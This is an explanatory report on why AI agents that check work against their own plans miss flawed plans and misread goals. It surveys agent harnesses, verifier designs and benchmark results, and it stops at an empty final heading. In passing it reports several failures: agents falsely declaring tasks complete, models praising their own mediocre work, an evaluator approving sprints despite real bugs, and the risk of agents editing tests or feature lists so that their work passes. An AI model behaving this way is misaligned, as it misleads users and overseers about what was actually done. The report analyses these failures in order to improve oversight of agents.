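# What an AI agent misses when it checks its work against its own plan

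## What a check against the plan compares

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out, reads the results and chooses again. The actions may be web searches, database queries, commands or file edits. A coding agent, for instance, directly changes the code in a developer's project, usually over several turns of conversation with the developer. A run is one attempt at a task, recorded as the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Papers often call it a "trajectory" or "trace".

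Many agents start a run by writing a plan that sets out the steps they will take and any completion criteria. The plan can be a visible to-do list or a few lines of reasoning. In a plan check, the agent or another model later compares the actions or results with that plan. The check takes little effort, needs no human, and uses a standard that already exists when the work ends. It finds real errors, but which errors it can find depends on where in the run things went wrong.

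### From the goal to the result

Between what a person wants and what an agent delivers lies a chain:

goal → request → interpretation → plan → actions → result

The goal is the outcome that the person who set the task wants. The request is what that person said or wrote, including any specification or tests supplied with it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, distinguishes a developer's intentions from their instructions in the same way. The agent receives only the request. It settles on an interpretation, often without writing it down, and bases its plan on that interpretation.

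One of their sessions shows how much can go wrong in the early links. A developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the visitor scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination" and that nobody needed to navigate by hand.

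The rest of this example is invented. Suppose the site has 47 memes and the developer wants numbered pages of 20 memes each. That makes three pages, with seven memes on the last. A sound plan would have the server send memes in groups of 20, divide the total by 20 and round up to get the number of page links, and make each link load its group.

Suppose the agent writes this same plan, but its code rounds down. The page shows two links, and visitors cannot reach the last seven memes. This is an execution slip, an action that fails to carry out a sound plan. Skipping a step also counts. Because the code contradicts the plan's "round up" step, the agent can find the mismatch by checking against the plan, provided that it looks at the code or the page.

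Let the agent instead write "round down" into the plan and follow it to the letter. It understood what the developer wanted but chose steps that do not get there. That is a flawed plan: one that would not reach the goal even if carried out exactly. The visitor sees the same two links and misses the same seven memes as before. But this time the plan check passes. Two identical pages get opposite verdicts, because the check measures distance from the plan and not distance from the goal. (Some flaws do surface during the work, as when a step needs a function that does not exist.)

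In the third run, the agent takes "paginate" to mean infinite scroll, as the real one did. It plans to load 20 memes, load 20 more when the visitor reaches the bottom, and test that the second batch appears. It does all of this without a bug, but it has misread the goal, so the plan serves the wrong interpretation of the request. Tang and colleagues classified about 27% of the breakdowns they studied as misread intent. The plan check correctly passes here as well, because the work matches the plan.

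Finally, the developer may type "numbered pages, 200 memes on each" when they mean 20. The agent reads this correctly, plans for it and delivers a single page with all 47 memes, so the work again matches the plan. A request that misstates or omits what the person wants is a specification error.

The last two failures are hard to tell apart. "Could we paginate?" doesn't specify which kind of control the developer has in mind, so one can blame the developer for leaving that out or the agent for how it filled the gap. A check against the plan would miss either error, because both happen before the plan exists.

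### The argument and two objections

Set out as premises, the reasoning behind these verdicts is short:

1. A plan check compares actions or results with the plan. The plan is its yardstick, the standard against which it measures the work.
2. The agent writes the plan from its interpretation of the request. If the request, the interpretation or the choice of steps is wrong, the plan contains the error.
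3. Work that follows the plan contains the same error.
4. So the work and the plan agree at exactly the point where both are wrong.
5. A plan check reports only disagreements between the two. Therefore it passes the work.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 5 follows from it. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about agents that usually hold. A vague plan may leave the mistaken detail unspecified, and the agent may then happen to get it right. An agent may also notice halfway that the plan is bad and do something better without saying so. A strict check against the plan would then reject good work, so relying on the plan can cause false alarms as well as let bad work through.

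*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the quality of an agent's plan separately from whether the agent followed it. "GPA" stands for goal, plan and action, and the grading is done by judges, which are language models that assess a run or its result. One judge scores Goal Fulfillment, whether the outcome satisfies the user's goal. Another scores Plan Quality, whether the plan suits that goal. A third scores Plan Adherence, whether the actions correspond to the planned steps, and its definition includes the words "independent of plan quality". The paper notes that an agent can follow its plan strictly and still not solve the user's request. High adherence suggests a right answer only if we assume the plan was good, which is what is in doubt. Adherence was not scored for two of the three agents examined, because the recorded runs did not contain the agent's high-level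 plan to compare the actions with.

Safety engineers studied a similar problem long before language models. In *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, a 1987 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Woods, Roth and Pople separate forming an intention (deciding what to do) from executing it. They were interested in wrong intentions because one of them can cause many failures at once. Operators who misjudge the state of a reactor may deliberately switch off several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, as happened at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Engineers call this a common mode failure because a single cause, here a mistaken belief, disables backups that are separate machines. Similarly, when an agent's plan and the work done from it both come from one misreading, their agreement is very weak evidence that the reading was right.

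Plans often contain criteria taken from the goal, so a check against the plan can sometimes reveal that the plan's own steps are wrong. For example, if the plan that rounds down also ends with the line "done when a visitor can reach every meme from a page link", a check against that line finds only 40 of the 47 memes reachable and fails the work. Premise 2 therefore applies only when the error is in the part of the plan that the check uses.

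The objection is weaker for the other failures, because the agent bases its completion criteria on the same interpretation as its steps. The agent that took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll would write "done when the next batch loads on scrolling". Copying the developer's word into the plan would not help much either. In the real session, the agent called its infinite scroll pagination, so it would have marked "done when the page has pagination" as met.

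A checker can also reread the request, and a sensible designer would want it to. It is then comparing the work with the request, which goes beyond a check against the plan. Examining whether the plan itself would reach the goal is a plan critique, another separate activity that can fail in different ways.

Real systems mix these activities, often within a single prompt, but the narrow sense is useful because "the agent checked its work" leaves unclear which comparison took place, and different comparisons can catch different errors. Rereading the request can expose a plan that drifted away from it. It may well miss a misread goal, if the same model reads the same four or five words and arrives at the same meaning. It cannot expose the developer's "200", because that error is in the request itself. Something in the request may look odd enough to prompt a question, but only the developer knows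 that they meant 20.

### What research on human error adds

Psychologists developed the idea that errors in doing differ from errors in deciding and have different chances of being discovered. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, traces it to Donald Norman (1981) and James Reason (1990). In their terms, a slip is carrying out an intended action wrongly, a lapse is omitting a required action, and a mistake is an error in forming the intention or choosing the method. Execution slips in agents include both slips and lapses. Flawed plans and misread goals are mistakes.

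The clearest evidence in Alexander's review that people notice their own slips more readily than their own mistakes comes from a 1984 experiment by Carl Martin Allwood. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems, and they caught 87% of their execution errors and 52% of their errors in solution method. Routine checks, made without noticing anything odd first, accounted for only 2% of the execution errors and 5% of the method errors. Most discoveries came when someone suddenly saw the error or found a result strange. A scheduled comparison with a plan is more like a routine check than like noticing a strange result, although sixteen people solving two problems are weak evidence for any claim about software.

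Alexander also gives an aviation case that matches the misread goal almost exactly. A pilot mishears an instruction from air traffic control and flies just as he or she thinks the controller wants. Every instrument reading matches the pilot's mistaken intention, so only the controller, who knows both the intended and the actual flight path, can detect the mismatch.

Alexander's own data fit this pattern less neatly. She analysed 245 incidents reported by airline crews and found no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who detected them. Controllers caught more than half of each. When she sorted the errors by the kind of thinking involved, pilots had caught 12 of their own 24 errors in unfamiliar problems, but about 19% of those in routine actions. This runs against the idea that people catch their own slips more easily than their own mistakes. Selection probably explains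 part of it, because a slip that a pilot corrects within seconds never becomes an incident report. Alexander thinks this is why the database holds so few slips. Still, the human evidence supports only a tendency to catch slips more easily. People can discover that their own plan was bad, mainly by looking at how things turned out, and an agent that looks at outcomes might do so as well.

When people do stay stuck on a wrong reading of a situation, help tends to come from someone else. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a synthesis of studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. Wrong assessments of the plant's state were mostly detected and corrected by other crew members who arrived with a fresh point of view.

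### Three ways a check can be independent

Designers can give an agent's check a "fresh point of view" by changing the standard for judging the work, the evidence or the checker, and they can vary each of these separately. A second model may help, but the agent doesn't necessarily need one.

If a different model, from a different company, compared the finished infinite scroll code with the plan, it might find slips that the first model overlooked. But it would still pass the work, because the plan calls for infinite scroll. The Plan Adherence judge of Jia and colleagues is a separate model with its own instructions, but it also checks the work against the agent's plan. The crew members in the nuclear studies, by contrast, could form their own view of what state the plant was in.

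A checker with independent evidence examines what happened directly instead of taking the agent's word for it. For example, it opens the page and counts the links rather than reading a summary that claims three. This helps catch false success claims, where an agent reports a task as done when it is not. In another session from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it. Better evidence would have exposed that failure, but it would not expose a problem with the infinite scroll, which exists and works.

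An independent yardstick is a standard that does not depend on the agent's interpretation. The developer's attempt to find the next page was one, and it exposed the misreading in a single turn. If the developer had written a test beforehand that clicks on "2" and expects memes 21 to 40, that would be another. Such a test can also contain errors, and if the developer wrote 200 there too, it would confirm the wrong page size.

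An outside check is one whose yardstick, evidence or checker does not come from the agent. The term is deliberately broad, so calling a check "outside" is less useful than saying which of the three comes from outside.

### A count of 1,000 runs

An invented example illustrates how much it matters if a check finds only execution slips. Of 1,000 runs, 100 contain execution slips, 60 follow flawed plans and 40 are based on misread goals, with no overlap. The other 800 are good. The plan check catches 90% of the slips and none of the other failures, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the good runs.

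| Kind of run | Runs | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Execution slip | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Flawed plan | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Misread goal | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |

Without the check, 20% of the delivered work is wrong. With it, the share falls to 12.6% (110 of the 870 accepted runs), but the check also rejects 40 good runs.

If an engineer raises the detection of slips from 90% to 100%, the check accepts 860 runs, 100 of them wrong, and the error rate falls only to 11.6%. If the engineer instead leaves slip detection at 90% and adds another check that finds half of the flawed plans and half of the misread goals, without rejecting any more good runs, 60 of 820 accepted runs are wrong, or 7.3%.

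These figures depend heavily on the mix of failures. If 180 of the 200 bad runs were slips, the same plan check would lower the error rate from 20% to 4.8%. A plan check is most of the checking such an agent needs. Suppose instead that a more careful agent made only 20 slips, with the 60 flawed plans and 40 misread goals unchanged. Before any check, 12% of its runs would be wrong, and the plan check, working as well as before, would lower that only to 10.9%.

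## How agent frameworks build these checks

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called a harness or framework, passes it the request, runs the tools it calls for and decides when the work may stop. Whoever writes the harness therefore decides who sets the standard for the work, who checks the work against it and what the checker gets to see. Designers have improved the checkers and their evidence considerably since 2024, but in most designs the standard still comes from the agent that wrote the plan.

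### Lists that the agent ticks off

In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the model can keep a to-do list. It adds an item as pending, switches it to in progress when it starts and marks it completed when it considers the item done. The same model writes the list, does the work and marks items completed, and it can mark an item completed without looking at the result. Anthropic now supplies the list by default only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without it. The work may not suffer, but without the list, anyone else has no written plan to compare it with. Jia and colleagues had the same difficulty with two of their three agents.

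*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version built by Microsoft researchers. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The Orchestrator keeps a task ledger of known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a step-by-step plan. It also keeps a progress ledger, where it answers five questions before each action: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next and what to tell that agent.

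Asking whether the *request* is satisfied goes beyond a plan check in principle. But the Orchestrator answers by consulting its own task ledger, which will contain the same mistake if it misread the request. The trigger for revising the plan is also narrow. The Orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter passes a threshold (two, in the experiments), it reflects on what went wrong, revises the plan and starts again. A plan that produces the wrong result without any loops or stalls doesn't trigger this revision.

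When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with one that only picked the next agent to act, performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The simpler version also lacked the plan, loop detection and explicit instructions, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the progress check. A later system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), keeps the progress ledger but has the user help settle the plan and approve any new one.

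### A feature list that starts out failing

A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. A project that lasts for hours therefore runs over many sessions, and each session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed when given a prompt like "build a clone of claude.ai". It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, see that a lot already existed and declare the job done.

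Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session, the "initializer agent", list every feature the finished product needs. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features. One entry is that the "new chat" button creates a fresh conversation. The entry includes the steps for checking this (click the button, verify that the conversation appears in the sidebar) and a field called "passes", set to false.

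Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe the routine for later sessions in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk about their work at Anthropic. The agent reads the progress notes, confirms that the application still starts and picks one feature that does not yet pass. It builds that feature, tries it in a browser and, if it works, changes its entry to passing.

A list of failing features, with steps for checking them, is a much better check than a to-do list. The failing features give a new session good reason not to declare the work finished, and the steps require using the product. However, the agent that built a feature still decides whether it passes.

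An agent in that position could also weaken the list to make its work pass. Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than text with formatting marks. In its guidance for Claude 4 models, Anthropic suggests reminding the model that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable". This is sensible, but it also protects the initializer's mistakes. Wilson said in the talk that the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

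### Planner, generator and evaluator

By March 2026 Anthropic had assigned building and judging to separate agents. It reported that agents asked to assess their own work praised it confidently, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a layout is good. Adding a second agent did not solve the problem by itself, because that agent is also a language model and tends to be generous to what language models produce. Anthropic separated the two roles because its engineers found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

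The resulting harness has three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Anthropic told it to be ambitious about scope but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry over into all the later work. A generator then builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator then writes the code, and the evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a program. The evaluator clicks around as a user would and tests the server and the database. It also grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below the threshold,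 the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The prompt asked for "a 2D retro game maker" with a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviors and a playable test mode. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to any input. The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much (about $200 for six hours, by Prabaker and Wilson's account), but its games were playable. The sprint contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The bugs the evaluator found included a mistake in the order of the server's routes, which the unit tests had missed, and a logic error affecting the delete key.

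This comparison covers only one run of each design on one prompt. It also cannot isolate what the evaluator contributed, because the three-agent run had a planner that expanded the one-sentence prompt into 16 features over ten sprints. The bug reports are better evidence of the evaluator's contribution. It found the bugs by using the application, and they are the kind of execution error that a check against a plan should find.

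In early runs, the evaluator would identify a real problem, then dismiss it as minor and approve the sprint. Over several rounds, an Anthropic engineer searched its logs for verdicts that a human would dispute and rewrote its instructions. Some bugs in deeply nested features still got through, and one generated level had a wall that the player could not jump past.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the build. The evaluator was now unnecessary for tasks that the new model could handle reliably alone. It was still useful on a harder job, a music production program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build, where it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Models newer than Opus 4.6 can probably handle even more tasks without an evaluator. More importantly for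 this report, the evaluator based its complaint about the clips on the specification, which it said explicitly called for such features.

### One misread sentence in the three-agent design

For example, the developer of the meme site might give this harness the sentence "Build a site for browsing trending memes, with pagination" and want numbered pages.

The planner takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll and writes in the specification that visitors page through the memes by scrolling. After that, the other agents don't have to interpret the developer's word. The generator reads the specification and proposes a contract under which the site shows 20 memes, loads 20 more when the visitor reaches the bottom, and never repeats one. The evaluator correctly points out that 47 memes do not divide evenly into batches of 20. It asks for a criterion that the last seven load too, and the generator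 agrees.

The generator then writes code with a bug that stops the last seven memes from loading. The evaluator opens the site, scrolls to the end, counts 40 memes and fails the sprint. After the generator fixes the bug, the evaluator counts 47 and passes the sprint. The developer then opens the site and looks for page 2, but all the memes are on one page.

The evaluator's evidence was independent throughout, but the misreading survived because the planner had already made it the standard. The contract review may not catch the misreading either. Anthropic intended that step to ensure that the generator was "building the right thing", but the evaluator gets its definition of the right thing from the specification, which the harness regularly inserts into its sessions and the generator's. The evaluator might still object on grounds of usability, because infinite scroll makes it hard to return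 to a meme from yesterday. But many good websites use infinite scroll, so that objection would rest on the evaluator's own taste.

A harmless version of this happened in the game-maker run. The planner added sound effects, shareable links and an AI level designer, none of which were in the prompt, partly because Anthropic had told it to look for places to use AI. The evaluator then checked the generator's work against the enlarged specification.

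### Tests that the planner writes

The planner can also write the checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner splits a task into subtasks and attaches checks to each. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are plain-language instructions for a model to apply. An executor carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task. A verifier then runs every check on the output and returns the subtask to the executor if any check fails. If the subtask fails three times, the planner reviews the record and writes a new plan, up to a default limit of five rounds.

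Xu and colleagues compared this with a system that uses a generic verifier, which gets only the subtask's instructions and context and must work out whether the output is right. GPT-4.1 did the planning and the smaller GPT-4o mini the execution. Planner-written checks raised accuracy from 29.0% to 41.2% on mathematics olympiad problems, and from 28.4% to 40.5% on a set of hard programming tasks called BigCodeBench-Hard. These gains are large, but GPT-4.1 alone scored 40.8% and 36.5%, so the full system barely beat it on the olympiad problems. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, the planner-written checks did worse than the generic verifier on questions that require searching several articles, scoring 64.6% against 79.0%.

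The paper also reports how often the checks were wrong. On the programming tasks, the generic verifier passed bad work 71.6% of the time, and the planner's checks did so 23.0% of the time. The system with the generic verifier solved 28.4% of those tasks. That figure and the 71.6% add up to 100%, so the verifier seems to have passed every wrong program. The planner's checks also rejected correct work 21.6% of the time, which the generic verifier never did. On the olympiad problems, the planner's checks passed wrong answers 55.4% of the time. With 41.2% of the problems solved, the checks must have passed most of the wrong answers.

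One olympiad problem shows a planner-written check working well. The problem asks whether some value of x never solves a given equation, whatever the value of another number, a. The executor rearranged the equation into a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. The planner's test substituted each value into the original equation and showed that −2 always solves it. The executor tried again and answered 2, which is correct. The test could expose the error because it used the original equation instead of retracing the executor's steps.

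If the planner misunderstands the problem, its tests will contain the same mistake, and the executor can't notice because it never sees the problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that badly specified checks could reinforce flawed reasoning. The retry loop could have this effect, since an executor that happened to reach the right answer would fail the faulty test and have to keep revising until its answer matched the planner's mistake. Stronger planners than GPT-4.1 should write better tests, but this weakness comes from the design rather than the model.

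### A condition from the user, judged by a second model

Claude Code also lets the user set the condition that work is checked against, by typing "/goal" followed by a completion condition. This condition is also the instruction to start work. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, then returns a verdict with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude keeps working, using the reason as guidance. The loop ends if the model judges the condition met or impossible.

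The evidence is weaker than in the three-agent harness because the judging model doesn't run commands or open files. It sees only what Claude has brought into the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to say how Claude should prove the result, for instance by running the project's tests and showing that the command exits without an error. Anthropic also suggests naming anything that must stay unchanged, such as other test files. Users who want firmer evidence can attach a script that Claude Code runs after every turn.

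For the meme site, the developer could enter the earlier page-2 test as the condition, and infinite scroll would fail it. Infinite scroll would probably pass a vaguer condition such as "the site has working pagination". An independent condition helps only if the user writes down the detail that the agent might get wrong, and people often don't know in advance which detail that is.

### Working backwards from the goal

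GSD, an open-source set of agents for building software with Claude, uses a *Plan Checker Agent* to look for flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out. The checker starts from what a phase of the project should deliver. It identifies what must be true for the phase to succeed, then checks which tasks bring each of those things about and whether the pieces connect. In GSD's example, a plan includes the task "create auth endpoint" but leaves out password hashing. An agent could complete every task in that plan and still produce an insecure login.

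The checker also uses information beyond the planner's own words. The project's roadmap lists numbered requirements, and the checker blocks any set of plans that leaves one out. If the user discussed the phase with GSD beforehand, a file records their decisions. For example, a plan for a table layout fails the check if the user chose cards.

A later version of GSD's instructions requires the checker to assume that every plan is flawed until evidence proves otherwise, and to look for plans that quietly reduce what the user decided on. The instructions cite a real incident in which a user had decided that a page should show costs calculated from a price table. The plan referred to that decision by its number, but proposed fixed labels as a "v1" and left the calculation for a future version. A checker that only looked for the decision's number would have approved the plan.

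If the file records a decision to use numbered pages, this checker should stop the infinite scroll plan. But it can only compare the plan with what somebody wrote down. If the file just says "pagination", or if the agent that held the discussion recorded its own misreading, the plan will match the file and the checker will let it through.

After the work is finished, GSD's Verifier Agent inspects the code, with instructions not to trust the builder's summary. It checks whether each required file exists, contains more than a placeholder and is used by other code. To stay fast, it searches the files without running the application, and it leaves a human to check visual appearance and complete user journeys.

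The verifier does not extend its distrust to the criteria it checks against. It first looks for a list of "must-haves" in the plan, which the planner wrote. If the plan has no such list, it uses the roadmap's success criteria, and if those are missing too, it works from the phase goal. It also looks separately for requirements that no plan has claimed, which can expose an omission. Both GSD agents consist of instructions to a model, and we can't tell from the instructions alone how many bad plans the model will catch.

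### The designs compared

| Design | Source of the yardstick | Checker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list in Claude Code | The working agent | The same agent | Whatever it has looked at |
| Magentic-One (2024) | The request, read alongside the Orchestrator's plan | The Orchestrator | The agents' conversation |
| Feature list (November 2025) | The initializer agent | The agent that built the feature | The running application |
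| Planner, generator and evaluator (March 2026) | The planner's specification, the sprint contract and Anthropic's grading criteria | A separate evaluator | The running application and its database |
| VeriMAP (2026) | The planner | Python programs and a separate model | The executor's output |
| Claude Code's "/goal" | The user | A small second model | The conversation only |
| GSD plan checker | The roadmap and the user's recorded decisions | A separate agent | The plan files |
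| GSD verifier | The planner's must-haves, or else the roadmap | A separate agent | The code, without running it |

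## Execution slips the check can catch

Most of the designs above check the work when a subtask, a feature or a whole build is finished. By then, one slip may have spoiled several later steps. A plan check can also run after every action if the plan includes a prediction of each action's result. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) built such a check and measured how much it helps.

### Predicting what each action will do

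An agent that reads the result of each action before choosing the next always works from the latest facts. But each choice takes a new call to the model, which has to reread the run's history. Writing several actions in one call uses less compute but is riskier, because the model chooses the later actions before it sees what the earlier ones did.

Zhu and colleagues keep the batches, with up to five actions per call, and have the model write beside each action a short prediction of what it will observe afterwards. The harness performs the actions in order and compares each observation with its prediction. If they match, the harness performs the next action without calling the model again. If they don't, it discards the rest of the batch and calls the model for a new one, starting from the latest observation.

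For text, a small model converts the prediction and the observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The harness then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists and counts anything above 0.6 as a match. For images, the model that chose the action judges whether the new picture matches the prediction.

Some actions, such as opening a drawer, only gather information, and there is little point in predicting what they will find. The harness performs these actions, which made up around 60% of the total, without a prediction or a check. If other kinds of action follow in the same batch, the harness discards them, because the model wrote them before it had that information.

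### The cup and the closed oven

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned to move a glass cup into an oven, close the oven, turn it on and wait. For the first action it predicted the result "You move the glass cup to the oven." Instead, the simulation returned a message that the cup could not go there because the oven wasn't open. The harness detected the mismatch and dropped the other three actions, and the model opened the oven before trying again.

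Without the check, the same model's batch continued after the failed move. It turned on the oven, waited ten time steps and inspected the oven, which was on with its door closed. All three commands ran successfully, so a check on the last command alone would have found nothing wrong, even though the cup was never in the oven.

Heating a cup in an oven is a sound plan, so forgetting to open the door is an execution slip. One could also call the batch of actions a small plan and the missing step a flaw in it. Either way, the check catches the problem because the action that needs the open door fails in the simulation. The check would not catch a missing step if every later action still worked as predicted.

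In the oven example, there was an explicit error message, and a much simpler program could have reacted to it. A run in EB-Habitat, a simulated home where a robot receives pictures, is a better argument for predictions. Qwen3.6-Flash had the robot try to pick up a pear that wasn't there. There was no error message, only a picture showing that the robot had picked up nothing. The picture contradicted the prediction that the robot would take a pear from the left counter, so the harness stopped the batch. The version without the check sent the robot to the sofa to put down a pear it wasn't holding.

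*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, made similar checks with ordinary program code. The model writes its plan as a Python function divided into subgoals, each ending in an assertion, which stops the program if a stated condition is false. In the paper's example, the agent must put clean lettuce on the dining table, but the first plan tries to clean the lettuce before the agent has gone to a sink. When an assertion fails, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three exchanges with the simulation. The model then adds the trip to the sink and resumes from step 3 instead of starting over.

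Assertions need conditions that code can read, such as the agent's location, and the agent may take several actions between assertions. Predictions written as sentences are vaguer but also work with pictures. Zhu and colleagues ran their method and AdaPlanner with the same model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Their method completed more tasks and used fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

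### How much the predictions gained

The main experiments compare three ways of acting and average the results over two or three models per benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 100. Token use is weighted by price and given as a share of what the same model used when it acted one step at a time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score, one action at a time | Score, unchecked batches | Score, checked batches | Tokens, unchecked | Tokens, checked |
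|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 88.81 | 83.58 | 88.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ScienceWorld | 271 | 89.37 | 82.56 | 88.87 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 66.94 | 56.56 | 67.77 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Acting in unchecked batches lowered scores by 5 to 10 points. Adding the check recovered nearly all of that loss, and slightly more than all of it on EB-Habitat, while still saving about a third of the tokens.

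The check didn't make agents perform better than acting one step at a time did. Across 28 pairings of model, benchmark and planning method, the average difference was 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because an agent that reads every result before choosing its next action can already notice that the oven is shut. The check lets it notice using fewer resources. About 11% of the ALFWorld tasks failed whether the agent used the check or acted one step at a time.

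A better test of the predictions themselves is to compare the full check with a version that also acts in batches but replans only when the simulation reports a failed action. The full check scored 3.73 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.21 higher on ScienceWorld, so the predictions seem to catch problems that error messages miss. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure comes from a single model. ALFWorld tasks are also scored as pass or fail, so the 3.73-point difference is five tasks out of 134.

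The check also depends on comparing predictions with observations correctly. Two graduate students labelled 300 such pairs from each benchmark. On ALFWorld, the automatic comparison matched their labels every time. On EB-Habitat, it matched in 202 of 232 cases (87%) where the action had failed and changed nothing, but in only 44 of 68 cases (65%) where the action had changed something and the question was whether it was the right change.

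Those 68 cases are closer to most office and programming work. If an agent's code rounds down where the plan specified rounding up, the code still runs without errors and page links still appear, so the checker has to notice that there are two links instead of three. Slips are fairly easy to catch in a household simulation that rejects impossible actions, so these results probably make the method look better than it is.

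Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, a match between prediction and outcome doesn't show that the strategy suits the task. The agent that misread "paginate" would correctly predict that 20 more memes would load at the bottom of the page. Second, the harness can only compare an outcome with a prediction after the action has happened. It can still keep the robot from walking to the sofa empty-handed, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the harness can detect a mismatch only after the damage is done.

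### Judging a whole run against its plan

The Goal-Plan-Action study by Jia and colleagues instead measures how well a judge can find departures from the plan in the record of a finished run. In their main test, an agent from the AI company Hugging Face answered research questions from GAIA. In this system, a manager agent writes a plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent, which writes its own plans.

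Human experts had already marked the errors in these runs for an earlier dataset. The 59 runs in the test set contained 281 marked errors. Two annotators assigned each error to one or more of six judges according to its cause, and a third person verified the assignments.

Experts labeled 65 of the 281 errors as Plan Adherence and 14 as Plan Quality. The most common labels were faulty logic (140) and badly made tool calls (128). Errors received about two labels each on average, so these counts don't divide them into separate groups. The Plan Quality count also doesn't show that the plans were nearly always good, because it covers only flaws that an expert noticed and marked.

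In a typical adherence error, the plan began with a search for a climate report, but the agent skipped the search and tried to open a file whose name it had guessed. In a plan-quality error, the agent's tools failed and it wrote an "updated" plan identical to the old one. Someone reading the record can spot both errors without knowing the answer to the research question.

Recall is the share of the real errors that a judge found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. The table also includes two measures of how stable the scores were.

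| Measure on the test runs | Plan Adherence | Plan Quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled errors | 65 | 14 |
| Errors found | 58 | 10 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with human scores on a three-point scale | 86% | 70% |
| Consistency over five repeated judgements (1 is perfect) | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Adherence does better in every row, as one would expect if comparing actions with a written plan is easier than judging whether the plan is good. The gap in recall is uncertain, though, because there were only 14 plan-quality errors. The 95% confidence interval for recall on those errors runs from roughly 45% to 88%, which overlaps the interval for adherence (79% to 95%). The gap was small on the development runs, which supplied the examples in the judges' prompts. There the judges found 56 of 61 adherence errors and 15 of 17 plan-quality errors.

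The precision figures need even more care. Jia and colleagues noticed that the experts' labels were incomplete, so a judge could lose precision for reporting a real error that nobody had marked. The figures also seem to be low because a judge loses precision for reporting errors that the annotators assigned only to other categories. The accuracy reported for each judge can be reproduced exactly by counting only the 281 labelled errors. On that count, the adherence judge reported 111 errors, of which the annotators had assigned 58 to adherence and 53 only to other categories. If so, those 53 were real errors, and a precision of 0.52 doesn't mean that half of the judge's complaints were baseless. It also doesn't show how often the judge would reject good work.

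Plan-quality judging also depended heavily on the prompt. With a generic prompt, which defined plan quality but did not describe the agent or give examples, the judge found a third of the plan-quality errors. Adding a handwritten description and examples raised this to 52%, and tuning the prompt automatically raised it to 76%. These three figures come from an automated grader that was stricter than the human reviewers. The reviewers credited the judge with 71% for the same handwritten prompt, so that figure is not comparable with the other three.

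The judges were instances of Claude Sonnet 4 reading finished runs, not agents checking their own work. Together the six judges found 267 of the 281 errors, while a single judge looking for everything at once found at most 154. An agent that gives its own work one quick overall review probably performs more like the single judge, although models newer than Sonnet 4 should do better in either role.

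### Departing from the plan for a good reason

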